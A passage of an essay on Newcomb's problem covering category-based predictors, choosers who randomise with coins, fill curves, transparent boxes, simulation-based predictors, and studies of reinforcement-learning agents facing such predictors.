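The predictor's overall accuracy rises from 80 to 91 per cent, and nine in ten two-boxers lose the million. The 70 readers who take one box also lose it, because the predictor now counts an interest in switching as part of their record. The 20 remaining two-boxers, who had not read the argument for switching, still get $1,001,000 because the predictor's data didn't reveal their choice.

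This applies to people who switch for reasons the predictor has seen before, but it doesn't rule out succeeding by switching. A predictor that is right 80 per cent of the time is wrong about some people, and they may include someone whose reason is new or leaves no trace in the data. It is hard to know whether one is such a person. As Neal notes, a participant may think of what seems a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes and conclude that the predictor can't have expected it. If the predictor uses narrow categories, that thought may be common among people with the same record.

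Pruss's argument has a similar difficulty. Taking both boxes doesn't change whether someone borrowed *Peer Gynt*, but it is evidence that they were never as firm a one-boxer as they thought, and a good judge of character may have noticed this earlier. Pruss seems right that a person who knew the prediction would do better to take both, at least by the standards of causal and evidential decision theory. But someone who is seriously thinking of acting against their own character probably can't learn the prediction by examining that character.

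*Functional Decision Theory* answers a version of this objection without questioning the person's self-knowledge. An agent who follows the theory may be 99 per cent sure that the box is full, because she knows that she one-boxes. But she reasons that if she took both boxes, her decision procedure would have produced a different output, and the predictor would probably have left the box empty. Her confidence that the box is full therefore gives her no reason to take both.

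### What a participant may know about their category

Neal makes this issue precise with a condition that he considers crucial to any Newcomb problem. Given the act they choose, nothing a participant knows should rationally change their probability that the prediction is right. If R is the predictor's accuracy and B stands for everything the participant knows, then

Pr(prediction right | one-boxing and B) = Pr(prediction right | two-boxing and B) = R.

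Participants know much about themselves that the predictor doesn't, so it isn't obvious that this condition can hold. Neal calculates what participants should believe given different amounts of information, usually with R = 0.7. The table shows some of his results, converted into the chance that the opaque box is full. Every row except the last assumes two categories.

| What the participant knows | Chance of a full box if they one-box | Chance of a full box if they two-box |
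|---|---|---|
| Not which category they are in | 70% | 30% |
| Their own category; both are the same size, and they have no idea how people in either choose | 70% | 30% |
| Their own category, which contains 20% of people; they have no idea how people in either choose | 63.1% | 36.9% |
| The same, but they begin by expecting about 40% one-boxing in their own category and 28% in the other | 76.9% | 71.3% |
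| Their own category, and that the predictor fills every box in it | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, participants know their category but not how people in it tend to choose, so deciding to one-box is some evidence that others in the category do the same, and hence that the predictor fills their boxes. Neal's example is a typical resident of Toronto who knows that 80 per cent of people there make the same choice, but not which one. If the resident began by thinking both possibilities equally likely, one-boxing should make them 80 per cent confident that one-boxers are the majority.

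The last row breaks Neal's condition. Participants in that category know that the prediction is right if they one-box and wrong if they two-box, so they know that the box contains $1,000,000, as if they had looked inside. Their choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking both boxes for $1,001,000 rather than one for $1,000,000.

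A participant who plans a favourable error can count on it only where their choice is no longer useful evidence about the box. To be almost certain of the error, they must be almost certain that the box is full even if they take both. If that chance, *b*, is above 99.9 per cent, then *a* − *b* must be below 0.001, because *a* cannot exceed 1, and the evidential case for one-boxing disappears. The fourth row of the table shows a case short of that point. A two-boxer there has a 71.3 per cent chance of a full box and can expect $714,000, but a one-boxer can expect $769,000, so an evidential decision theorist still takes one box.

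Viger and colleagues accept one case in which the choice and the forecast are independent. A contestant falls ill just before a show, and a friend whose choice nobody has predicted takes her place. They agree that the friend should take both boxes and should hope that the original contestant was an unwavering one-boxer. If so, the friend gets $1,001,000, because the money depends on the forecast about the original contestant.

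### The philosophy student on the game show

Knowing one's category can also reveal that the opaque box is empty. Viger and colleagues open their paper with a game-show story meant to illustrate the ordinary Newcomb problem. The first contestant, a single working parent of three, takes one box and wins $1,000,000. The second, a philosophy graduate student, says Cassandra asked her only whether she studied philosophy. Her classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant for passing up $1,000. The student takes both boxes, finds nothing in the opaque one, and mutters that otherwise she would have left with nothing.

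Neal argues that the student is right to take both boxes, although the story is meant to favour one-boxing. She knows what Cassandra asked and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. If she took only that box, she would be the rare one-boxer in a two-boxing category and would get nothing.

Neal fixes the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who has just started her studies and hasn't heard what her classmates think. If she considers herself a typical philosophy student, her choice is now evidence of how such students choose, and so of Cassandra's forecast. If she thinks her military background sets her apart, it is much weaker evidence, because Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students without being any good at predicting former intelligence officers.

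Neal recommends taking both boxes in the repaired story too. He argues that every possible full explanation of how the student's traits relate to the forecast would make two-boxing the right choice, so she needn't know which one is correct. He cites the philosopher John Pollock, who imagines that the predictor relies on a gene. A person who took a genetic test would take both boxes whatever the result, so Pollock thinks they should do the same without paying for the test. Ahmed disagrees, because the choice is a symptom of what is in the box before the test but not afterwards. He thinks the person therefore faces two different problems and may rationally answer them differently. Both sides agree about what the tested person should do, so that case can't settle their disagreement.

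### When both boxes are transparent

In a well-known variant, the person can see what is in both boxes before choosing. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the person would take only that box on seeing the million there. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both take the extra $1,000 even if they saw the million. A good predictor foresees this, so they usually find the second box empty and leave with $1,000.

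In the transparent problem, seeing the million gives people the same information as the last row of the table, but those who would take both boxes seldom see it. The predictor there goes by exactly what a person would do on seeing the million, whereas the category predictor fills the box because of the person's record, whatever they do when they learn that it is full.

An evidential decision theorist could avoid this by committing to one-boxing in advance. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes that this requires understanding the situation fully and having a chance to commit before seeing what is in the boxes.

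Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing even when the agent can see that the box is full. It compares the average earnings from each response to a full box, including cases where the predictor anticipates that response and leaves the box empty. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, someone who would one-box on seeing the million gets $1,000,000 in 99 per cent of cases. In the other 1 per cent they see an empty box and take the $1,000, for an average of $990,010. Someone who would take both gets $1,001,000 in 1 per cent of cases and $1,000 in the rest, for an average of $11,000. Updateless decision theory gives the same answer because the agent chooses a policy before taking the sight of the money into account.

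This result holds even if the predictor is far from perfect. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that functional decision theory typically one-boxes here if the predictor is better than chance and the two sums are reasonably far apart. With the usual sums, the predictor needs to be right just over 50.02 per cent of the time.

Viger and colleagues think that letting people look in the box first makes the problem incoherent. A "defier" who takes both boxes when the million is there and only the empty box when it isn't would make every forecast wrong, so no predictor could be 99 per cent accurate about her. This difficulty arises if the forecast is about what she will actually do, but not if it is only about what she would do on seeing a full box. The predictor then correctly expects that she would take both and leaves the box empty, so she goes home with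 nothing.

Functional decision theorists can take both boxes against some predictors that use categories. A forecast based on library loans, like one based on shoe size, seems not to depend on the borrower's decision procedure, so a functional decision theorist who had borrowed *Peer Gynt* would take both boxes. Similarly, *Functional Decision Theory* recommends smoking to someone who may have a lesion that causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. The answer is less clear if the predictor's figures come from people who reasoned about the problem much as she does, because the forecast might then depend on her decision procedure.

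## A chooser who tosses a coin the predictor cannot foresee

A predictor that relies on records fills the box for a whole category of people, including some who then take both boxes. One person can produce the same mix of choices by leaving the decision to chance. If the predictor can foresee the person's plan to toss a coin but not the result, it has to make the same forecast however the coin lands, and that forecast will sometimes be wrong.

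### Two coins and a full box

A LessWrong post called *Cheating Omega* works out such a plan. Once the predictor, Omega, has set up the boxes, the narrator will toss two quantum coins, take both boxes if both coins land tails, and otherwise take only the opaque one. Each coin's result depends on a quantum event, which the narrator assumes Omega can't predict. Omega knows only that the narrator will one-box with probability 3/4. Since one-boxing is more likely, Omega predicts it and fills the opaque box.

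Three of the four equally likely results then pay $1,000,000, and the fourth, two tails, pays $1,001,000. The average is $1,000,250, $250 more than a reliable one-boxer gets from a perfect predictor.

The gain is K times the probability of two-boxing, so a chooser can increase it by two-boxing more often. Two-boxing 40 per cent of the time gains $400, and two-boxing 49 per cent of the time gains $490. At exactly 50 per cent the two acts are equally likely, and above that Omega expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The gain can therefore approach $500, but it reaches $500 only if Omega fills the box in a tie. A chooser who two-boxes 51 per cent of the time can expect only $510 in total.

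Omega errs in the chooser's favour only when both coins land tails. On the other three results Omega is right, and the chooser gets what any correctly predicted one-boxer gets. For this chooser *a* and *b* are both 1, as they were for people whose boxes the predictor always fills. The chooser gets the million because they are likely to one-box, and the coins add only a chance of the extra $1,000.

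The plan also works against a less accurate predictor. In the post's example, Omega works out the likelier act as before but then reverses 1 per cent of its forecasts at random. The two-coin chooser expects $990,250, compared with $990,000 for a one-boxer and $11,000 for a two-boxer. If Omega reverses 49.9 per cent of its forecasts, the three figures are $501,250, $501,000 and $500,000. The advantage over one-boxing stays at $250 because the reversals empty the box equally often for the one-boxer and the two-coin chooser. The reversals can also hurt the two-coin chooser, who leaves with nothing about 37 per cent of the time in the second case.

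When Omega is guessing, two-boxing beats every plan with coins. The two-boxer averages $501,000, not $500,500 as the post says, and that is at least $500 more than any plan that one-boxes at least half the time. The two-coin plan beats plain two-boxing once Omega is right about settled choosers more than about 50.04 per cent of the time.

The post's conclusion that Newcomb's problem "is not Newcomblike" for someone with quantum dice goes too far. Suppose the coins land heads and tails, so the plan requires one-boxing. A causal decision theorist will take both boxes anyway. A good predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so causal decision theorists can profit from the coins only if they can bind themselves in advance to obey them. Evidential decision theorists may also be tempted to take both boxes if they are sure that Omega expected them to follow the coins. But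 their readiness to overrule the coins is some evidence that Omega expected something else, the same difficulty that Pruss's firm one-boxer faced.

### What counts as a coin

The narrator of *Cheating Omega* accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which both results of a quantum coin toss happen, in separate branches of the universe. Even a predictor that knew the whole future would then have to choose a single setup of the boxes for all the branches. As the post acknowledges, the plan doesn't depend on this interpretation or on quantum coins. Any coins whose results this particular predictor can't foresee are enough.

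A computer's random-number program may fail that test, because a predictor that knows the program and its starting value can reproduce the sequence. Neal gives a human equivalent, in which someone decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. They probably won't know the result until they do the sum, but a predictor that foresaw the rule could look up the number.

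People are also poor at producing random choices unaided. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *PHYS771 Lecture 18* a simple program he wrote to guess whether a person would next press "f" or "d". It was right about 70 per cent of the time, partly because people alternate too often. For one student, who said he "just used his free will", it was right exactly half the time.

### The fill curve

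Whether a coin helps depends on how the predictor responds to the odds. Let *p* be the probability that the chooser will one-box, and let f(*p*) be the probability that the predictor fills the box for such a chooser. The graph of f is the *fill curve*. If the predictor can't foresee the toss itself, the box is equally likely to be full whichever way the coins land. The chooser gets M whenever the box is full, and also gets K on the tosses that end in two-boxing. Expected winnings are therefore

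f(*p*)M + (1 − *p*)K.

Two-boxing one percentage point more often is worth $10 to the chooser, but it costs M times the resulting fall in f, the chance of a full box. The change therefore pays only if f falls by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. In general, a little more two-boxing pays where the slope of the fill curve is below K/M, and a little more one-boxing pays where it is above. A mixture can beat both pure choices only if the curve rises steeply somewhere and then flattens before *p* reaches 1.

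Anyone deciding beforehand what sort of chooser to be can use this formula, whatever their decision theory. Once the boxes are in place, causal decision theorists care only about the second term, so they would set *p* to 0. Updateless decision theorists would still choose whichever *p* gives the highest total.

The table applies the formula to four predictors, with a noisy predictor of 90 per cent accuracy as the last.

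| Predictor | Fill curve | Always one-box | Toss two coins | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likelier act | 1 if *p* is above 1/2, 0 if below | $1,000,000 | $1,000,250 | $1,000 |
| Fills the box with probability *p* | *p* | $1,000,000 | $750,250 | $1,000 |
| Leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises | 1 if *p* = 1, otherwise 0 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Noisy, 90 per cent accurate | 0.8*p* + 0.1 | $900,000 | $700,250 | $101,000 |

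Only the first predictor rewards a chooser for using the coins. Its curve is flat except for a jump at one half, so a chooser can lower *p* from 1 to just above one half without making an empty box any more likely. The gain depends on where the jump is. One commenter on the post suggests that Omega could require a probability of one-boxing above 99.95 per cent, which would limit the gain to 50 cents. The commenter had first proposed a probability of exactly 1, but others objected that nobody can guarantee that, if only because a person might die before choosing.

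Aaronson proposed the second predictor when a student asked why a coin toss wouldn't avoid the paradox. This predictor fills the box with the same probability *p* with which the chooser will one-box. The slope of the fill probability against *p* is therefore 1 everywhere, a thousand times K/M, so any increase in the chance of two-boxing loses a thousand times as much expected money as it gains. In his blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, Aaronson gives the same calculation and warns readers not to think they can "wiggle out" of the paradox with a coin.

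This predictor often makes mistakes about people who toss coins, but the mistakes don't help them on average. The two-coin chooser takes both boxes when the opaque box is full in 18.75 per cent of all games, and takes only the opaque box when it is empty in another 18.75 per cent. Each favourable error is worth M more to the chooser than a correct forecast, and each unfavourable error costs M, so they cancel. The chooser averages $750,250, the same as with a predictor who could foresee every toss, though individual results vary more.

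The closing scene of *Cheating Omega* reaches the same figure with a stranger argument. Omega admits that it only guesses by tossing a quantum coin, but says it destroys the universe whenever it guesses wrong, so anyone still alive has only seen it guess right. The narrator counts only the surviving branches, calculates that the two-coin plan is worth $750,250, and takes one box.

### Guessing wrong about the predictor

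The third predictor in the table is Nozick's original. As Neal points out, its treatment of people who randomise comes from the first endnote of Nozick's 1969 essay. A two-coin chooser gets $1,000 on two tails and nothing on the other three results. The expected winnings are therefore only $250, the amount that was a bonus with the first predictor, and even a plain two-boxer does better.

A chooser may not know which of these predictors they face. Let *s* be their probability that it names the likelier act, and suppose the only alternative is Nozick's. One-boxing pays M in either case, if both are perfect at reading plans. The two-coin plan pays M + K/4 with probability *s* and K/4 otherwise, which averages *s*M + K/4. It beats one-boxing only if

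1 − *s* < K/(4M) = 0.00025.

The chooser must therefore be more than 99.975 per cent sure of facing the first predictor, because a one in 4,000 chance of facing Nozick's would cancel the expected gain. A chooser who two-boxes almost half the time has more to gain, but must still be more than 99.95 per cent sure. If the alternative is Aaronson's predictor, the threshold is 99.9 per cent, whatever odds the chooser sets.

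It would be hard to reach that confidence by studying the predictor's record. All three predictors treat settled one-boxers alike, and settled two-boxers too, so thousands of correct forecasts about such people don't show how a predictor treats someone with a coin. The chooser needs to know how earlier coin tossers fared. If Nozick's predictor never makes mistakes, a single full box for one of them would rule it out. Aaronson's is harder to exclude, because it fills the box for a two-coin chooser three times in four. A chooser who initially thought it as likely as the first predictor would have to see 25 two-coin choosers in a row find a full box before the plan, with its gain of $250, became worth trying.

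### Is a coin against the rules?

In Gardner's 1974 column, Nozick put the clause about randomising in the statement of the problem, in parentheses, rather than in a note. Later retellings often omit the clause, including the one that *Cheating Omega* starts from. Several commenters there accuse the narrator of changing the problem, and one insists that a predictor that can't foresee dice isn't Omega. The post's author replies that a perfect predictor is only the limiting case of the predictors that could exist, and that any physical predictor could face a source of chance it can't foresee.

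Neal also sees no good reason for the clause. He compares it to a rule that the predictor withholds the million from anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. Randomising is a common strategy in games, so it seems odd to penalise it.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Nozick, because using logarithms doesn't make a chooser harder to predict, whereas following an unforeseeable toss limits how accurate any predictor can be. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and someone who two-boxes one time in four makes that impossible. His clause protects the predictor's record by giving people who want money a strong reason not to toss. Still, there are other ways to deal with coins. Aaronson's predictor imposes no special penalty for randomising, and Neal notes that it preserves the conflict between the theories, because evidential decision theory recommends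 *p* = 1 and causal decision theory recommends *p* = 0. However, this predictor may be right about a coin tosser only half the time.

Neal thinks the issue seldom matters, since participants in the standard problem typically have no reason to randomise. That is true if the fill curve is a steep straight line, but if the predictor names the likelier act, randomising can be worth up to $500. Neal himself makes an exception for a predictor that runs several unreliable simulations of the chooser.

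### What accuracy means when people toss coins

Once people randomise, the predictor's accuracy no longer shows what a chooser can expect. In an example of Neal's, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that always knows which group a participant is in, and predicts that group's more likely choice, correctly predicts 80 per cent of those who end up one-boxing and 80 per cent of those who end up two-boxing, so *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2.

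A predictor that misreads one in five people with settled intentions would have the same rates. With that predictor, a one-boxer expects $800,000 and a two-boxer $201,000. In Neal's example, however, the box is always full for the first group, who average $1,000,200, and always empty for the second, who average $800. Nobody could use a list of forecasts and choices alone to tell the two situations apart.

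The example also breaks Neal's condition that, given the act participants choose, nothing they know should change the probability that the forecast is right. Someone who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can work out that the predictor expected one-boxing. The forecast is then certain to be right if they one-box and wrong if they two-box. Neal suggests a weaker condition for such cases, which concerns only the probability, before the toss, that the forecast is right. That probability is still 0.8, because it equals the chance that they one-box.

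Accuracy could instead mean correctly forecasting the odds, an alternative Neal mentions but doesn't pursue. A forecast of one-boxing would then count as right whenever *p* is at least one half, however the coins land. By that standard the predictor in his example is never wrong, yet the two-coin chooser still makes $250 more on average than a one-boxer.

If many choosers tossed coins, the predictor's record would be a poor guide for everyone else. *Cheating Omega* asks how the next chooser could tell whether a poor record came from an unreliable predictor or from unpredictable choosers. Suppose everybody so far has one-boxed with probability 0.51. A predictor that always expects the more likely act has filled every opaque box and has been right only 51 per cent of the time. Everyone who took both boxes left with $1,001,000, so the record suggests that two-boxing is safe. A newcomer who believes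 this and firmly resolves to take both boxes will find the opaque one empty. The rates *a* and *b* describe how the predictor has done with past choosers, and they predict the newcomer's winnings only if the newcomer has similar odds of one-boxing.

### Choosing a policy and learning one

Two papers on artificial agents use predictors that respond to the odds. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent built on infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true state of the world. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it judges each policy by the worst outcome it considers possible.

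In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability *p* of one-boxing from a set of candidates, and the program then draws an act at random with that probability. A predictor of accuracy A, between 0.5 and 1, reads *p* and forecasts one-boxing with probability

f(*p*) = (2A − 1)*p* + (1 − A).

This is the noisy predictor in the table. At A = 1 it is the same as Aaronson's, and at A = 0.5 it guesses without regard to *p*. The fill curve is a straight line with slope 2A − 1, so one of the pure choices is always at least as good as any mixture. M is ten times K here, so one-boxing is best above the familiar threshold of 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every *p* earns an average of $5.50. The chooser's best average reward is higher at every other accuracy, reaching $6 against a predictor that guesses and $10 against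 a perfect one.

Over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, two-boxing below the threshold and one-boxing above it, and its average reward matched the theoretical optimum. This is a check that the program works rather than a discovery about Newcomb's problem, because the agent starts out knowing all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that it has nothing to learn in this setting. Its distinctive caution about worst cases also seems to make no difference when everything is known, and anyone who maximised the formula for expected winnings would choose the same policy. Aryal and colleagues contrast the agent with causal decision theorists but accept that evidential decision theorists would also one-box when the predictor is accurate enough.

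An agent that has to learn from experience may do much worse. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study *value-based* learners, which estimate the average reward of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates for that policy become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*. A policy is ratifiable if every act it selects is at least as good as any alternative, given how the environment responds to that policy.

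In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 units with probability *p*, as with Aaronson's predictor, and the transparent box holds 5. Always one-boxing is the best policy and earns 10. But suppose a learner one-boxes nine times in ten. Its one-boxing rounds average 9 and its two-boxing rounds average 14, so it starts to two-box more. When it one-boxes half the time, the averages fall to 5 and 10, but two-boxing still earns 5 more. The only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which earns 5 rather than 10.

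The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on anything, and a learner that stops trying two-boxing may get stuck on one-boxing, to its own benefit. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove a weaker condition, that all the acts they keep taking must be equally good. The two-coin plan fails even this condition, because it uses both acts and, given the plan, two-boxing always pays K more. The plan earns more than one-boxing against a predictor that predicts the more likely act, but a value-based learner can't settle on it. The learner would two-box more and more often, and once it did so more than half the time, the predictor would leave the box empty.

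Aryal and colleagues' agent differs from value-based learners because it compares whole policies, and so takes the predictor's response into account. Value-based learners compare acts, and treat the predictor's response to their policy as a fixed part of the environment. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier studies, learners that assigned values to policies usually converged on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

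It matters whether the predictor foresees the act or only the odds. If it forecasts the act with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, then one-boxing rounds pay more on average than two-boxing rounds. The problem becomes an ordinary one in which rewards depend only on the act, and a value-based learner can learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues think their own version, in which the predictor foresees only the odds, is more realistic for AI systems, which can at least act pseudo-randomly while anyone who knows their source code can predict the odds. Calculating those odds exactly from the code may not be feasible, but a predictor can always estimate them by sampling the agent's actions. The chance of a full box then rises gradually with *p* instead of jumping at one half.

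## A predictor that runs copies of the chooser

A predictor can estimate what a chooser will do by running a copy of the chooser and watching what the copy does. The predictor needs little more than the code to copy a computer program, but it would have to simulate a person's thinking in detail. It then fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box.

Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy requires such a simulation, because a choice may depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or whether the participant's pencil lead breaks mid-calculation. Statistics about other people don't reveal such things. His predictor measures the participant's brain and body in the examination room, then simulates the participant thinking in an equally detailed copy of the deliberation room. The simulation runs faster than real time, so the predictor can set up the boxes before the real participant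 starts to deliberate.

Present technology is nowhere near being able to run a copy of a person. Quantum physics also rules out a perfect copy, because nobody can duplicate a quantum state without disturbing it. Neal guesses that a close simulation is possible in principle, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be easier to simulate, since a predictor could copy it exactly and run the copy in the same artificial surroundings.

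### What a favourable error would require

The predictor errs in the chooser's favour when the simulated chooser takes one box and the real chooser takes both. This can't happen if the simulation is exact and nothing in it is random, because both choosers then reason identically in identical circumstances. A reader of Aaronson's post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* joked that he would assume he was the simulation and take one box, so that the real him could get both. Aaronson replied that the real him would reason the same way and also take one box.

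The two choosers must therefore differ in something they observe or in some random event. Suppose someone plans to take both boxes if a certain event happens and otherwise to take one. Each time the event happens to the real chooser, they gain K. Each time it happens to the simulated chooser, the predictor leaves the box empty and the real chooser loses M. The plan beats plain one-boxing only if

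Pr(event in the real room) × K > Pr(event in the simulation) × M.

With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, a plan to take both boxes only if some event happens pays off on average only if the event is more than 1,000 times as likely in the real room as in the simulation. Suppose pencil leads break for one real participant in 100, and the simulation leaves out such accidents. A plan to take both boxes if the lead breaks is then worth an extra $10 on average. If leads also break in one simulation in 100,000, the gain disappears. An ordinary coin doesn't work as a signal, because it lands tails as often in the simulation as in the real room.

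A chooser would also have to know which events the simulation leaves out, and couldn't learn that from anything in either room. The most obvious difference comes when the box is opened, after the choice has been made. A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated person would find on opening the box, and another asked why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation at that point, since it already has the answer it needs.

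Even when such a predictor makes mistakes, choosers may not be able to exploit them. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal imagines a careless assistant who sometimes sets up the boxes wrongly after an accurate simulation. These errors have nothing to do with how anyone thinks, so nobody has reason to believe that they in particular can beat the game. If the simulation instead went wrong whenever a participant thought of one particular argument, people who knew that argument could exploit the error. Neal accepts that errors of this kind would undermine the problem.

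### The chooser may be the simulation

Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes because the choice comes too late to affect what is in them. But if the predictor uses a simulation, the chooser may be the simulation, whose choice does affect what goes in the boxes. Aaronson made this argument in a blog post in November 2005. Neal published it the following year, and mentioned that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on the idea twenty years earlier.

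In his version, Aaronson claims that predicting this choice is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it reliably could predict anything else about you. He imagines a chooser who remembers a summer camp, a counsellor and some hidden candy bars, notices that "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar" has 27 letters, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee that, the predictor must have reproduced her memories. Aaronson concludes that it is running a copy of her, and that she can't tell whether she is the copy. Pinching herself wouldn't help, because the copy would do the same. He restated the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where he points out that if you are the simulation, your decision can affect the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way".

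Neal sets out what the real person receives in each case.

| | You are real; the simulation took one box | You are real; the simulation took both | You are simulated; the real person takes one box | You are simulated; the real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **You take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000 whatever the simulation did. If you are simulated, it gains the real person $1,000,000 whatever they do. With an equal chance of being either, the average causal effect of taking one box is a gain of $499,500, so causal decision theory recommends it. One-boxing remains better as long as the chance of being the simulation is above K/(M + K), or 1 in 1,001.

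Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would certainly advise taking both. In his 2006 paper, Neal replies that if you are the simulation, the friend may not be there. A friend who was there and understood the situation would advise taking one box.

Evidential decision theory also recommends one-boxing here, so the case can't show which theory is right. But Neal thinks it weakens one argument for evidential decision theory, which is that many people feel one-boxing must be correct when the predictor is almost never wrong. If only a simulation could be that accurate, causal decision theorists can agree with them.

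### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the simulated person is conscious, or is at least something the chooser might turn out to be. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than on what it is made of. Someone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences can reply that they themselves have experiences, so they are not the simulation. Neal would then treat the simulation like a forecast from categories and recommend taking both boxes. But an accurate simulation would reason the same way and also take both, so people who rely on this reply will usually find the opaque box empty.

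Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the predictor may not have to simulate anyone. If behaviour alone makes something a copy of you, perhaps you should treat any forecast that is sure to match your act as something you might be. This extends the argument to more predictors, but it is much harder to accept than the claim that you might be a detailed working copy of yourself.

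The simulated chooser must also care about what the real one wins. If it cares only about itself, it gets nothing from either choice, since the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon afterwards. It should therefore decide as if it were real, which on causal decision theory means taking both boxes. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and the real chooser, who is just as selfish, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

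Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulated chooser has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that it isn't the real one. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who doesn't care about a near-identical person would seem to have no reason to care about their own future self. In 2006, he mentioned a chooser who had always intended to give the money to charity. This handles the difficulty more simply, because the real and simulated choosers then want the same thing.

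Some of Aaronson's readers questioned whether the predictor needs a full copy. A commenter called Wolfgang suggested that simulating a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson answered that the simulation has to cover anything the choice might depend on, and that people can make their choice depend on any memory or feeling they like. Wolfgang then imagined that Aaronson's solution had become famous. The predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. If most such people took one box, the predictor could fill that box for all of them without simulating anyone, and they would do better to take both.

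This difficulty is serious because it applies to exactly the people who find the argument convincing. If a predictor relies on the fact that they have accepted the argument, it is using a record, and causal decision theorists who know that have no reason to think they may be inside a simulation. But the trick, like borrowing *Peer Gynt*, stops working once many people use it.

Another objection is that the case is no longer Newcomb's problem. Participants are supposed to know how the game works, including that the boxes are already set up when they choose. Someone who may be the simulation doesn't know this. Neal accepts that one could rule out the case for this reason, but he thinks no version of the problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be possible. The objection matters if the aim is to test decision theories, but a chooser who faced such a predictor would still have to decide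 what to do.

### A predictor that only sometimes simulates

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin and, on heads, decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. A one-boxer expects $750,000 and a two-boxer $251,000.

Philosophers disagree about how likely the chooser is to be the simulation in this case. The real chooser exists however the coin lands, but the simulated one exists only on tails. Some would keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it equally between being real and being simulated, which gives a 1/4 chance of being simulated. Others would weight each situation by the number of choosers expected in it, which gives 1/3. The same dispute arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin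 toss and can't tell the wakings apart.

Both answers are far above 1 in 1,001, so a causal decision theorist takes one box on either. They can lead to different choices if the predictor rarely runs a simulation. Suppose it runs one with probability *s* and otherwise fills the box at random. A policy of one-boxing then earns more than two-boxing if *s* is above K/M, or 0.1 per cent. People who count choosers one-box above exactly that threshold, but people who divide the probability do so only if *s* is above about 0.2 per cent. If *s* is 0.15 per cent, the second group takes both boxes and loses an average of $500 each.

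Cooper and colleagues show that this agreement extends beyond the example. If a predictor's forecast depends on independent runs of the chooser, and choosers count copies in this way, then causal decision theorists can always follow the policy that is best in advance without wanting to deviate. Other policies may also have this property.

This result also requires that choosers cannot tell themselves apart from the copies. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. The twins may still reason alike, but each knows which twin they are, so neither has a causal reason to cooperate.

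### Three runs and a majority vote

If a predictor can't measure a brain perfectly, it may add randomness to its simulation to represent what it doesn't know. Repeated runs can then give different answers, and the predictor can base its prediction on the majority. Neal shows that a chooser facing such a predictor may do best by choosing at random.

Neal considers three simulated runs of the chooser. The real and simulated choosers all know how the predictor works, and each independently takes one box with the same probability *p*, using coins or something similar. To keep the calculation simple, he ignores other reasons why the simulated choosers might disagree, such as one of them losing concentration.

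The predictor fills the box if at least two of the three simulated choosers take one box. All three do so with probability *p*³, and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so the fill curve is

f(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Expected winnings are highest at *p* = 0.999833, where the slope of this curve, 6*p*(1 − *p*), equals K/M. The chooser should therefore take both boxes about once in 6,000 games. This wins $1,000,000.08 on average, 8 cents more than always taking one box.

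The chooser gains because the predictor goes by the majority of its three runs. If the chooser takes both boxes with a small probability *e*, the box is empty only when at least two simulated choosers do the same, which has a probability of about 3*e*². At *e* = 1/6,000, the predictor errs in the chooser's favour about once in 6,000 games, and the extra $1,000 each time averages nearly 17 cents a game. The box is empty about once in 12 million games, which costs about 8 cents a game. With a single run, as with Aaronson's predictor, the chance of an empty box is *e* itself, so the chooser does best by always taking one box. The same is true if the predictor makes three runs but fills the box only when all three simulated choosers take one box, because the chance of an empty box is then about 3*e*.

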